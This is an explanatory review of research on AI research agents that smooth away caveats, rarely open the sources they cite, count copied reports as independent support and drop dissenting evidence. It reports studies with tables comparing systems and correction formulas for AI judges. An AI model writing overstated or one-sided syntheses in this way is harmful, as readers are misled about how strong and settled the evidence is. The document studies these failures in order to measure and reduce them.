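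The first step is to extract the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, in the report's own words and with every nearby hedge. Dropping a "may" would make a conclusion stronger than the one in the report, so the measure could flag an overstatement that the report didn't make.

In the second step, two agents go through every document the report cites, including those cited for other claims. A support agent collects passages that back the claim, while a skeptic agent collects passages that contradict or limit it, or that report successes of rival methods. In the example, papers on two token-based models, Emu3 and Show-o, support Luna's claim. A paper on Transfusion, which predicts text tokens but uses diffusion for images, contains evidence against it.

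The third step identifies the aspects of the claim that the documents discuss. These include how the two approaches compare in performance and efficiency, and how well each fits the training methods of language models. The fourth step files each passage under an aspect, whichever side it supports. This puts two results from the Emu3 paper next to each other. Human raters preferred Emu3's images to those of SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, but Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on GenEval, an automatic test.

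In the last step, a judge decides on the smallest change that would make the claim faithful to the collected evidence:

| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Revise something important, such as the scope or the confidence |
| 4 | Recast the conclusion as much narrower or as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

Singha Roy and colleagues count a score of 3 or more as material smoothing and 4 or more as severe. They instruct the judge not to weigh the sides by counting passages, and to hold a claim only to what it asserts. For example, one failure refutes "this method always works" but not "this method can work".

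Luna's claim scored 4. The judge found good evidence that image tokens are a workable and improving approach, but in several of the cited studies, diffusion or mixed designs scaled better or needed less computing power. The score seems a little harsh, since Luna wrote "appears more promising", limited the claim to general-purpose models, and was answering a question that asked for a preference. Still, a comparison has to account for the other side's results, which were in Luna's own sources.

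The example also shows a limit of the method, which is that the judge receives only the extracted conclusion and the evidence, not the rest of the report. If a section on exceptions follows a bold conclusion, that section doesn't affect the score. The score is therefore unfair to the report as a whole, though it is probably a fair measure of what the report conveys to the many readers who remember only the conclusion.

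### Results for seven systems

Singha Roy and colleagues took 125 questions from four existing test sets, most of them about AI and computer science, and extracted 5,674 claims from the systems' reports. DR Tulu and QUEST are open research agents, and the GPT and Claude models used ordinary web search. The ranges below show each system's lowest and highest results across the four sets.

| System | Mean score | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or more |
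|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.82–1.93 | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.66–1.95 | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.20–2.42 | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.30–2.55 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu | 2.49–2.70 | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| QUEST | 2.50–2.88 | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.05–3.27 | 85–93% | 22–35% |

Most smoothed claims scored 3, meaning they pointed in the right direction but left out an important condition. Few claims needed replacing altogether. The share was at most 2% for any commercial system, though it reached 7% for QUEST on one set.

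Gemini's reports cited 31 to 49 documents on average, compared with 9 to 20 for Luna and Sol. This could worsen its scores even if it wrote no more boldly than the others, because the skeptic agent has more pages to find objections in. Systems that cited more documents tended to score worse. But among reports by the same system, the number of documents made almost no difference overall (Sol was an exception), so Gemini's result probably has more to do with how it writes.

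Like a citation check, SmoothScore is based only on the documents that a report cites, so a system could get excellent scores by citing only pages that support its conclusions.

### Three patterns

Singha Roy and colleagues describe three patterns that recur across systems. One is unsupported composition, in which an agent combines findings that hold separately into an untested conclusion. In one report, an agent claimed that three techniques for saving computation would together let enormous models run without a matching increase in delay. Each technique saves time in some settings, but each also adds some overhead, and the agent cited no test of all three together. Syntheses are especially prone to this error because their purpose is to combine findings.

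Scope expansion means stating a result without the conditions under which it held. In a claim that scored 4, Sonnet 5 wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, generalises to new kinds of problem, while training a model on worked examples tends to make it memorise. Its sources contained evidence for that contrast, but also direct evidence that training on examples can generalise, sometimes better than reinforcement learning.

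Premature closure means treating an open question as settled. One report discussed federated distillation, which lets hospitals and other institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. It said the method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between the institutions' data while "strictly preserving" privacy. According to its sources, the method reduces the problem, but performance still drops as the differences grow, and attacks on privacy remain possible. The report's claim scored 5.

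The patterns overlap. Gemini wrote that a car which combines satellite positioning with motion sensors and laser maps is safe from fake satellite signals, because the signals "fundamentally" cannot change the road ahead. Singha Roy and colleagues classify this as composition, but the wording fits closure equally well. They don't say how common each pattern is.

They also noticed more smoothing in answers to two kinds of question. "Which approach is more promising, and why?" implies that there is a winner, and the agent may drop qualifications to justify its choice. Requests for an overview of a topic may lead the agent to generalise from one finding to the whole field. They based these observations on reading examples, and did not ask the same question in two ways to test whether the wording caused the difference.

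### How seldom agents opened what they cited

Luna wrote mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, shorter than many abstracts. On ResearcherBench, the largest of the four sets, it opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%). In 45 of its 65 reports, it opened none of the documents it cited.

Sonnet 5 fetched 34 of 1,458 cited pages in full, or 2%. It may have seen far more of its sources than that, because Anthropic's search tool also returns page content. The tool returns this content in encrypted form, so the researchers couldn't see how much text Sonnet received from the search.

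A language model that doesn't read the body of a paper can miss the doubts that authors often put there. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an open OpenAI model rate the strength of the main claim in the abstract, discussion and conclusion of about 14,000 articles. In six of eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. The two exceptions covered the humanities and the social sciences. All eight journals belong to one publisher, and Thelwall did not test whether summaries written from abstracts make stronger claims, so it is plausible but untested that relying on abstracts leads to overconfident reports.

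Some of the overstatement also comes from the researchers, because an agent that accurately repeats an overstated abstract will overstate the findings too. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a tool to score how far authors' claims go beyond the results in their own papers, using more than 10,000 sets of claims and evidence from two machine learning conferences.

Opening pages doesn't by itself prevent overstated claims. QUEST visited 74% of the pages it cited on ResearcherBench, and 55% of its claims there still scored 3 or more. One likely reason is that a separate model reads each page and gives QUEST an extract chosen to fit what QUEST was looking for, which can again leave out the qualifications.

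### Full documents and better instructions

To test whether reading the full sources helps, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 rewrite their reports on 61 ResearcherBench questions. For some rewrites, the model received the full text of every document its first report had cited and could not search. For some, it was told to state the conditions of each result, point out disagreements, avoid combining separate findings into a stronger conclusion, and use conclusive language only where the sources justified it. The table shows the share of claims that scored 3 or more.

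| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

The combination did more than its two parts added together. For Luna, the separate gains add up to about 10 percentage points, while the combined gain is 17. For Sonnet, the figures are about 27 and 36. This makes sense because a model can't report a condition it hasn't seen, and may leave out one it has seen unless told to include it.

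The instructions closely resemble the judge's criteria, so some of the improvement may come from writing to match those criteria. The change to Luna's report on federated learning in healthcare was a real improvement, though. The first version recommended a combination of safeguards. The rewritten version still gave the reader that answer, but added that the documents don't show that the combination eliminates the legal or technical barriers.

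Another rewrite is less convincing. Luna was asked how a model can keep old knowledge while learning new things. Its first report recommended soft protection of important parameters and advised against freezing them permanently. The rewritten report said that such parameters need protection and listed freezing as one of several methods. The score improved from 4 to 1. Singha Roy and colleagues say that the central takeaway stayed the same, but the second version allows freezing, which the first rejected. The second version is more faithful to the sources but less useful to someone choosing a method.

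SmoothScore can't penalise a report for saying too little, since a vague claim needs no caveat. *CalBrief* (Fu, Kang and Zhao, 2026) shows that this error is easy to produce. Fu and colleagues collected 16 small sets of AI papers and 96 conclusions, and human annotators labelled the support for each conclusion as moderate or weak. They then built a system with explicit rules for downgrading conclusions, for example when nobody had validated a result elsewhere. Its labels matched the human labels for only 3% of the conclusions. Answering "moderate" every time would have matched 64%, and three models asked directly for a label matched 64 to 69%.

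Part of this failure comes from the scoring. The system could also answer "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence", which the human labels didn't include, so these answers always counted as wrong. But ordinary models also gave these two answers when they had the option, even without any rules, and Fu and colleagues attribute about 63% of the system's shortfall to this. Their pilot is small and doesn't show that the calibration instructions made Luna or Sonnet too cautious, but it shows why a test of those instructions should also count conclusions that are weaker than the evidence.

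### What the judge's errors do to the headline figures

Two of the researchers scored 73 claims by hand without knowing which system had written them. The judge's score was within one point of the first annotator's for 93% of the claims, close to the 96% between the two annotators. Agreement was weaker on which claims scored 3 or more, the threshold that matters for the headline figures. The first annotator gave 62% of the claims that the judge put at or above that threshold a score of 3 or more.

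The obvious correction is to multiply each headline rate by 0.62. On ResearcherBench, this lowers Gemini's rate from 93% to 58%, Sonnet's from 60% to 37% and Luna's from 29% to 18%. However, it removes the judge's false alarms without adding the smoothed claims that the judge missed. If p is the share of claims the judge flags and m is the share of unflagged claims that the annotator would have flagged, the corrected rate is:

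corrected rate = 0.62p + m(1 − p)

Singha Roy and colleagues don't report m, the share of claims passed by the judge that the annotator would have flagged. This hardly matters for Gemini, because the judge passed so few of its claims that the corrected rate must be between 58% and 65%. It matters a great deal for Luna, because if m were 15%, Luna's corrected rate would be about 29%, the same as its uncorrected rate.

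The figure of 62% may not apply equally to each system either. It comes from claims by Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini together, and a judge's flags are more often right for a system that smooths a lot than for one that rarely does. The standard correction therefore uses two other error rates, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of truly smoothed claims that the judge flags. Specificity, q₀, is the share of sound claims that it passes. The judge's flags are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms, so if θ is the true rate:

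p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both of a judge's error rates from a sample that people have labelled, and gives the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If this judge flagged 60% of a system's claims, the true rate would be 50%. If it flagged 29%, the formula would give a rate slightly below zero, because this judge would flag 30% of claims even in a report with no smoothing.

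With only 73 labelled claims, the better formula might not improve the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a corrected rate can have a larger error than the raw one, and that applying the same correction to two systems can bias the comparison if the judge is more accurate on one than on the other. The hand-scored claims suggest that this is a concern here. The judge was more lenient than the annotator on Luna, with an average score of 1.71 against 1.96, and stricter on Gemini, with 3.04 against 2.71. The gap between the two systems is therefore 1.33 points on the judge's scores but 0.75 on the annotator's.

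The order of the three systems seems fairly reliable, because the annotator, GPT-5 and two other judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) all ranked them the same way. The percentages seem much less reliable, because scores vary with the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave even Luna's claims an average of 2.88, higher than GPT-5 gave DR Tulu's. The gap between the OpenAI and Claude systems comes from an OpenAI model's scores, and nobody has checked it by hand, because the hand-scored sample contained no Claude reports.

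The evidence that SmoothScore collects did better in a separate test. Luna and Sonnet revised their reports without searching again, and GPT-5 graded the results against criteria written by experts. Revising with the collected evidence raised Luna's score by 4.4 percentage points and Sonnet's by 12.0, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 when they revised with no new material. Revising with the full documents raised the scores by 4.1 and 9.7, and the models had five to ten times as much text to read. So SmoothScore's early steps find material that experts consider important, whether or not its final score is sound.

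### Earlier evidence from single papers

Models also overstate conclusions when they summarise a single paper. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether each summary turned a result about a particular group into a generic statement about a whole category, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

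One original conclusion was that two specific doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described dulaglutide as an "effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and omitted the doses and the 26-week period.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had already written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. They report that the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely to contain a broad generalisation, but this figure is an odds ratio (4.85), which overstates the difference in likelihood when the outcome is common. If 20% of the human summaries generalised, for example, about 55% of the models' would, a little under three times as many. That is still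 a large difference, although experts writing for other experts set a high standard.

When simply asked to summarise medical abstracts, LLaMA 3.3 70B introduced a generalisation absent from the original in 71% of cases, ChatGPT-4o in 48%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 14%. None of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made most of them generalise more, and roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion overall. DeepSeek's rate rose from 29% to 67%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 14% to 8%. Singha Roy and colleagues' instructions may have worked better because they named specific things to do, such as stating the conditions of a result, whereas "avoid inaccuracies" doesn't specify what counts as inaccurate. The studies also used different models and measures, so this explanation needs a direct test.

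Peters and Chin-Yee measured changes in wording but did not check whether the evidence justified the broader version. Some of the changes look harmless. One abstract said that bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity. DeepSeek's summary changed this to "is associated", and many scientists would accept either. But readers may not understand such sentences as the writer meant them. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generic statements of research findings, and found that their interpretations differ.

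People also overstate findings when they summarize research, even research about this problem. Utrecht University's press release *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* says that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. But the study it describes found conclusions broader than those in the original text, and the 73% comes from one model with one prompt.

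Peters and Chin-Yee collected their last summaries in March 2025, and researchers have since tested much newer models in other ways. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. Human raters ranked the human summary higher in 66 to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and the type of text. They rated the human summaries more faithful and more informative, but GPT's and Claude's more coherent. A summary can be rated less faithful for inventing a fact or for dropping a condition, so these ratings don't show whether the newer models overgeneralise as often as the older ones did.

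SmoothScore tests even newer models and measures something closer to the same fault, but in long reports that draw on many sources. Peters and Chin-Yee advised people to use Claude for scientific summaries because it stayed closest to the originals. Singha Roy and colleagues found that both Claude systems smoothed about twice as often as the two from OpenAI, so that advice may not apply to newer models or longer reports.

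## How repeated sources and missing dissent look like agreement

A report can describe each source correctly and still give a wrong impression of how many people agree. Suppose the report on school hours says three sources confirm the rise in marks at Northfield, and cites a local newspaper, a parents' website and an education company's blog. If all three copied the figures from the school's press release, they amount to one source. The sentence would still pass a citation check, because each page supports it.

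Sources are independent if they gathered their information separately. A report creates a manufactured consensus when the way it selects, counts or describes its sources makes the people who hold the evidence seem to agree more than they do. A system can do this without anyone intending it, by counting sources that repeat each other as independent confirmations or by leaving out sources that disagree. Asking a second model may not reveal the mistake, because models tend to choose the same papers and make the same errors.

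### What a copy is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much independence matters. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that a claim has a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a report like this is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Each independent report then triples the odds:

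- Three independent reports: 1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/4, or a probability of 87%.
- One report and two copies of it: 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, or a probability of 43%.

So the same number of pages can make the claim very likely or leave it slightly less likely than not. Real copies often fall in between. If the two editors who copied the story had each phoned the school before reprinting it, and each call multiplied the odds by a further 1.2, the probability would be 52%.

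News outlets often publish near-identical articles. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample held only about 28% of the full collection and so left out many of the matching articles.

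They also labelled 150 of the linked pairs by type, with help from an AI assistant. In 52 pairs, both outlets ran the same news agency story. In 40, the outlets had the same owner, and in 31 they licensed the same piece, reproduced a press release or republished another outlet's article. The other 27 were false matches, caused by shared text such as login pages. Removing such text before matching left the overall share at 18.9%.

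The study's software compares runs of five words. It caught 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of the 600 rewrites that three language models produced from 200 articles. If outlets use models to reword agency stories, this kind of matching will miss most of the copying. The 18.9% figure also covers only news. In research, one trial can appear as a conference abstract, a journal article, a press release and several blog posts, but the study doesn't measure how often that happens.

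### Whether models discount copies

Metales and colleagues tested how models treat copied reports. They invented people and news outlets so that the models had no other knowledge to draw on. They then showed four models one or more reports of a false claim about one of these people and asked whether the claim was true. Some prompts added a note that all the reports were reprints of one agency story. The table shows the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

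| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 10 copies | 3 copies with note | 3 different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% | 100% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at almost the same rates as false ones, since they had only the reports to go on. Accepting a false claim here therefore doesn't show carelessness. It is more informative to look at how much the acceptance rate changes when copies add nothing new. For phi4 it rose from 21% to 90%, and the note made no significant difference. But both small models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, so they don't simply count copies. The names of the outlets also affected acceptance. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama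 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected once it had the note and accepted no claims. Copies don't make the original report any less credible, so its acceptance rate should have stayed near the 64% for a single report. Gemini also rejected every true claim that came with the note. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treats the note as a warning instead of counting sources.

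The yes-or-no format probably exaggerates this. When Gemini could also answer "Unsure", it did so for 89% of claims with one report and for all of them with the note, which is a reasonable reaction to an unconfirmed story. With the same option, it accepted 11% of claims on one report, 59% on three identical copies and 100% on three differently worded reports, so copies influenced it too. Different wording is only weak evidence of separate reporting, because a language model can reword an article in seconds.

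Splitting a document into passages can also make a single source look like several. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four models the same 160 words of evidence for one side of a question, either as one record or as four. Splitting the words into four records raised the probability of that side's answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. The reverse error, merging passages from four separate sources into one record, lowered the probability by 9 to 32 points.

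Some of this effect came from formatting, since four records have more headers than one. In a stricter version, both prompts had the same six slots, headers and length, and the effect shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points but kept the same direction in all 16 comparisons. In another test, on made-up products, four passages restated one advertising brief, and splitting them helped the advertiser with three models but hurt it with the fourth. So the way a system divides its sources can change the answer, but nobody can predict the size of the change, or always its direction, without testing the particular model.

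Some models do discount repeated sources. *GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) arranged evidence about fictional claims as a network of linked pages and asked models how probable each claim was. With one supporting study, GPT-5-mini's average answer was 76%. It was 72% when five paths led to that same study, and 80% when they led to five separate studies. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. The smaller Qwen3-4B went from 88% to 95% when the same study was repeated, and its answer was no higher with five separate studies.

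GPT-5-mini did much worse when it had to explore the network itself in at most six steps. The network contained one study for the claim and one against. When five routes led to the supporting study instead of one, GPT-5-mini more often missed one of the two studies, and the share of claims for which it correctly judged the balance of evidence fell by 62 percentage points. Two of the three Qwen models became more accurate under the same change, so the effect isn't general. But GPT-5-mini's result shows how repetition on one side can use up a model's steps before it finds the evidence on the other.

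Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that models consistently favour some types of source over others, but that repeating information from a less credible source can reverse these preferences.

Most of the models in these experiments were small or old, and none of the experiments tested a deep research agent writing a full report. The 90% figure for phi4 is therefore weak evidence about the best current systems. But even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini, the more capable models in the group, discounted copies in some conditions but not in others, so a better model won't necessarily discount them reliably.

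A safer approach is to remove the copies before the model reads the evidence. Metales and colleagues inserted their claims into real news articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies. The share of false claims it accepted fell from 57% to 9%, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 points. Part of that gain was built into the test, because they removed the copies with the same software they had used to find them in the first place.

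For reworded copies, where that problem doesn't arise, acceptance fell from 67% to 14%. This result came from a different test, which flags a report as a copy if it adds few names, numbers or quotations to an earlier one. It wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports, but it recognised just 17% of the pairs in which journalists had worked from a common source, because journalists usually add their own details.

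Counting sources without judging them works badly. Metales and colleagues tried a rule that accepted a claim once two apparently separate groups of reports had made it. If the software links each copy to its original 92% of the time, the chance that it misses at least one of ten copies and counts it as a second source is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. The rule also rejects every true story that only one outlet has covered.

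### How disagreement drops out

Repeated sources make one side of a debate look more widely supported than it is. A report can also leave the other side out, as most systems in the DeepTRACE audit did on debate questions. Qadri and colleagues trace this to how a language model produces what looks like consensus. Its answer reflects the most probable pattern in its data, which may be a majority view that nobody has defended against critics, rather than an agreement people reached through argument.

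ConflictScore measures how far a text's claims go against some of its own sources. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, break a text into single claims and have a language model compare each claim with every source separately. Each source supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one source supports it and at least one contradicts it. They report two scores, and lower is better for both:

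- The count score is the share of claims that are in conflict.
- The ratio score is the average, over all claims, of contradicting sources / (supporting + contradicting sources).

In the worked example, four of six claims are in conflict, so the count score is 0.67. The ratio score is 0.38. An older method, which passes a claim if any source supports it, would give the same text a perfect score.

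The measure rewards a report for describing disagreement among its sources. In the school example, suppose the search had found all seven studies, and the judge had decided that two support "Later starts raise marks" and five contradict it. The claim would be in conflict, with a ratio of 5/7. Now suppose the report had instead said that marks rose at two schools, but that five studies of whole districts found no change except where pupils slept longer. A source counts as supporting a claim if it supports any part of it, so all seven would support this version and the ratio would be 0.

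Siyi Liu and colleagues tested the detection step on 2,293 labeled claims, and Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly classified 93% of them as in conflict or not. They then gave three models conflicting web pages on 100 contested subjects, such as whether endless scrolling is good web design, and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. About half of the claims in these reports were in conflict. Instructions to hedge and consider every perspective did little to reduce that share. For GPT-5.4 Mini, it fell from 51.3% to 50.4% with the basic instructions and to 50.2% with more detailed rules. For Qwen3-32B, the detailed rules raised it from 53.9% to 55.8%.

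This looks worse than the smoothing results, where similar instructions roughly halved the rate for models that had the full documents. The difference may come from the scoring. A balanced report might say that one designer recommends endless scrolling and another advises against it. If that sentence is split into two claims, each contradicts a source, so the report scores badly even though it describes the dispute fairly. Siyi Liu and colleagues point this out. A count score of 50% therefore doesn't show that half of the claims would mislead a reader.

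The ratio score also indicates that GPT-5.4 Mini mostly agreed with the majority of the pages it received, which the paper doesn't discuss. Its score was only about 0.15, and about half of its claims were in conflict, so contradicting sources made up at most about 28% of the relevant sources for those claims on average. Following the majority is sensible if the pages are independent, but a poor policy if the majority consists of copies.

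In their experiment, models answered questions about common misconceptions, were told where the sources conflicted, and answered again. This usually helped. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 74% of its wrong answers on the questions with conflicts and changed only 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. But one model first answered correctly that chewing gum is legal in Singapore and that only importing and selling it are banned, then changed its answer to say that chewing gum is illegal because that claim appeared on several authoritative-looking pages.

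Disagreement can also disappear when language models discuss a problem in groups. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used records of 100 human groups discussing a logic puzzle. Players see four cards and choose which to turn over to test a rule, such as "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other". Shao replaced each person with a language model agent, gave it that person's original answer, and let the agents discuss the puzzle.

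Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51% ended in full agreement. The agents standing in for those groups agreed fully 85% of the time when the model answered directly and 96% when it reasoned first. Across all 100 groups, only 24% of the human groups agreed, so the gap looks much larger, but about a fifth of the people never posted a message. Shao therefore relies on the comparison of 45 groups, though he chose it after seeing the results.

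Groups that agreed were often wrong. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", so that the model couldn't recall the well-known solution, 99% of the reasoning groups still agreed, and 74% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer. In another test, with the model that answered directly, letting agents read each other's messages raised correct agreement from 26% to 55% of groups and wrong agreement from 5% to 32%.

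The experiment used one puzzle and mainly one model, and the agents were imitating people, not reviewing evidence. In a small trial on the ethics of AI in hiring, which has no correct answer, the agents were more stubborn than the people, so the results don't show that agents always agree too much. But some research systems have one agent draft a report and others criticise it, and Shao's results are a good reason not to treat the agents' final agreement as a sign that the criticism worked.

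### Eleven models with similar taste

Even a system that discounts copies and reports dissent has to choose what to cite, and models tend to choose the same papers. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to write short reviews and position pieces. The sources came from a pool of 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. For each piece, a model received 30 of these papers, chosen at random, and could cite at most ten. The papers kept their real titles and abstracts but had invented authors, random dates and no citation counts.

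The twelve most-cited papers received between 23% and 30% of the citations, depending on the model, compared with 15.6% if the models had chosen at random. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although every paper appeared in its input about 30 times. Random choice would almost never leave a paper uncited.

The models also preferred the same papers. The correlation between two models' preferences averaged 0.77 to 0.83 within a company and 0.63 to 0.70 between companies. Drawing citations equally from all eleven models still left 72% of the excess concentration. The best possible mixture left 55%, little better than the 60% left by using only the least concentrated model.

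The preference depended on the papers' content. When Alemohammad and colleagues moved titles and abstracts to other records, GPT-5 mini's preferences moved with them, and rewording the abstracts made almost no difference. The models favoured theory and core methods over applications. A short review probably should cite core methods, so this isn't obviously a fault, but it becomes a problem when someone takes the overlap between several models' reading lists as a sign that those papers are the important ones.

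Alemohammad and colleagues compared the models with eight experts, who showed no detectable shared preference and agreed with the models no more often than expected by chance. One expert completed 41 of the 53 tasks, which weakens the comparison because most of the pooled choices came from one person. That expert's choices were also inconsistent from one task to the next. The expert could have judged carefully and seen merit in all of the papers, or become bored and clicked at random. Excluding that expert didn't change the overall result, but it left only 12 tasks.

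The effect also depends on how few papers the models can cite. Without the limit of ten, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no measurable preference. A deep research report with 50 citations may therefore be less affected at this stage, although its search engine has already selected which sources it can draw on.

### Why a second model adds little

If two models cite the same study and reach the same conclusion, the reader has two accounts of one study. Comparing the accounts can reveal a mistake that only one model made, but not a mistake that both made.

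Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how much this matters. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept only 0.5% of false claims, so checking with the first model removes nine tenths of the second one's errors. If the first model makes every error that the second makes, both accept 5%, and the check removes none. In general, if p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors:

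share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between their answers. With the error rates above, that correlation gives a shared error rate of 2.1%, four times what it would be if the models erred independently.

Choosing models from different developers did little to stop them from accepting the same false claims, and each model's accuracy matters more than who made it. Gorbett and colleagues read the models' internal signals and found that pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the signals.

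The same arithmetic applies to larger panels. If the errors of k models have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 for a panel of nine, which makes it equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test.

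A majority vote can do worse than a single good model. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but voting doesn't reveal which one.

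Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes as each other. This may be partly because strong models fail mainly on questions with a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions faulty questions as one possible explanation for confident errors that OpenAI and Anthropic models shared, but its sample was too small to settle whether they were the cause.

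Asking a second model is still worthwhile, mainly because it may disagree with the first. If their answers can't both be true, the reader knows which claim to check. When they agree, the reader will usually learn more from opening the study they both cite than from asking a third model.

### When the question is settled

Some questions have settled answers, and a report that presents them as open also misleads its readers. This error is called false balance. A system that learned to look for dissent everywhere would make this error constantly, and some of the measures above would reward it for doing so.

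ConflictScore treats all sources as equally reliable. Suppose a report says that the Earth is round, and its sources are nineteen astronomy pages and one flat-Earth site. The count score treats this conflict the same as an even split. The ratio score is better, at 1/20, but the report could still improve it by mentioning the flat-Earth view. Siyi Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They tried having a model rate the sources' trustworthiness first, but this raised accuracy on the test of common misconceptions only from 85.0% to 85.2%.

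Sources can also differ without disagreeing. *Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) examines questions with several answers, only some of which conflict. If one page says that dogs can test positive for the virus that causes COVID-19 and another says that cats can, a report should list both, but if two pages give different figures for the same rise in temperature, it should say that the figures conflict. In an example from Siyi Liu and colleagues, the search engine Perplexity recommended vaccination for everyone without mentioning the exception for people with severe allergies. Including the exception would make that answer more accurate without suggesting that doctors are divided over vaccines.

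Models differ in how firmly they hold to settled facts. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, gave groups of agents starting opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared each group's average before and after discussion. On debatable topics like remote work and nuclear power, the average barely moved for any of the four models tested. Groups of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 agents moved about 46 points towards rejecting the claim that the Earth is flat, whatever opinions they started with, and 27 to 28 points on the claim that vaccines are harmful. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash agents moved less than half a point on either claim, so they ended up almost exactly at the average of the opinions they were given.

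Yang calls the movement of the Claude and GPT groups an artifact because he is asking whether the agents really influence each other. For a synthesis, that movement is the better behaviour. A writer who knows that the Earth is round shouldn't average that knowledge with whatever a search returned. But a model may hold to an outdated or mistaken belief just as firmly, and someone using the test can't distinguish that from correct knowledge without knowing the right answer.

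### What to compare a report with

A measure of manufactured consensus therefore needs an outside reference for how much agreement there really is. Counting the sources a report cites can't provide one, because the measure is partly meant to test how those sources were selected.

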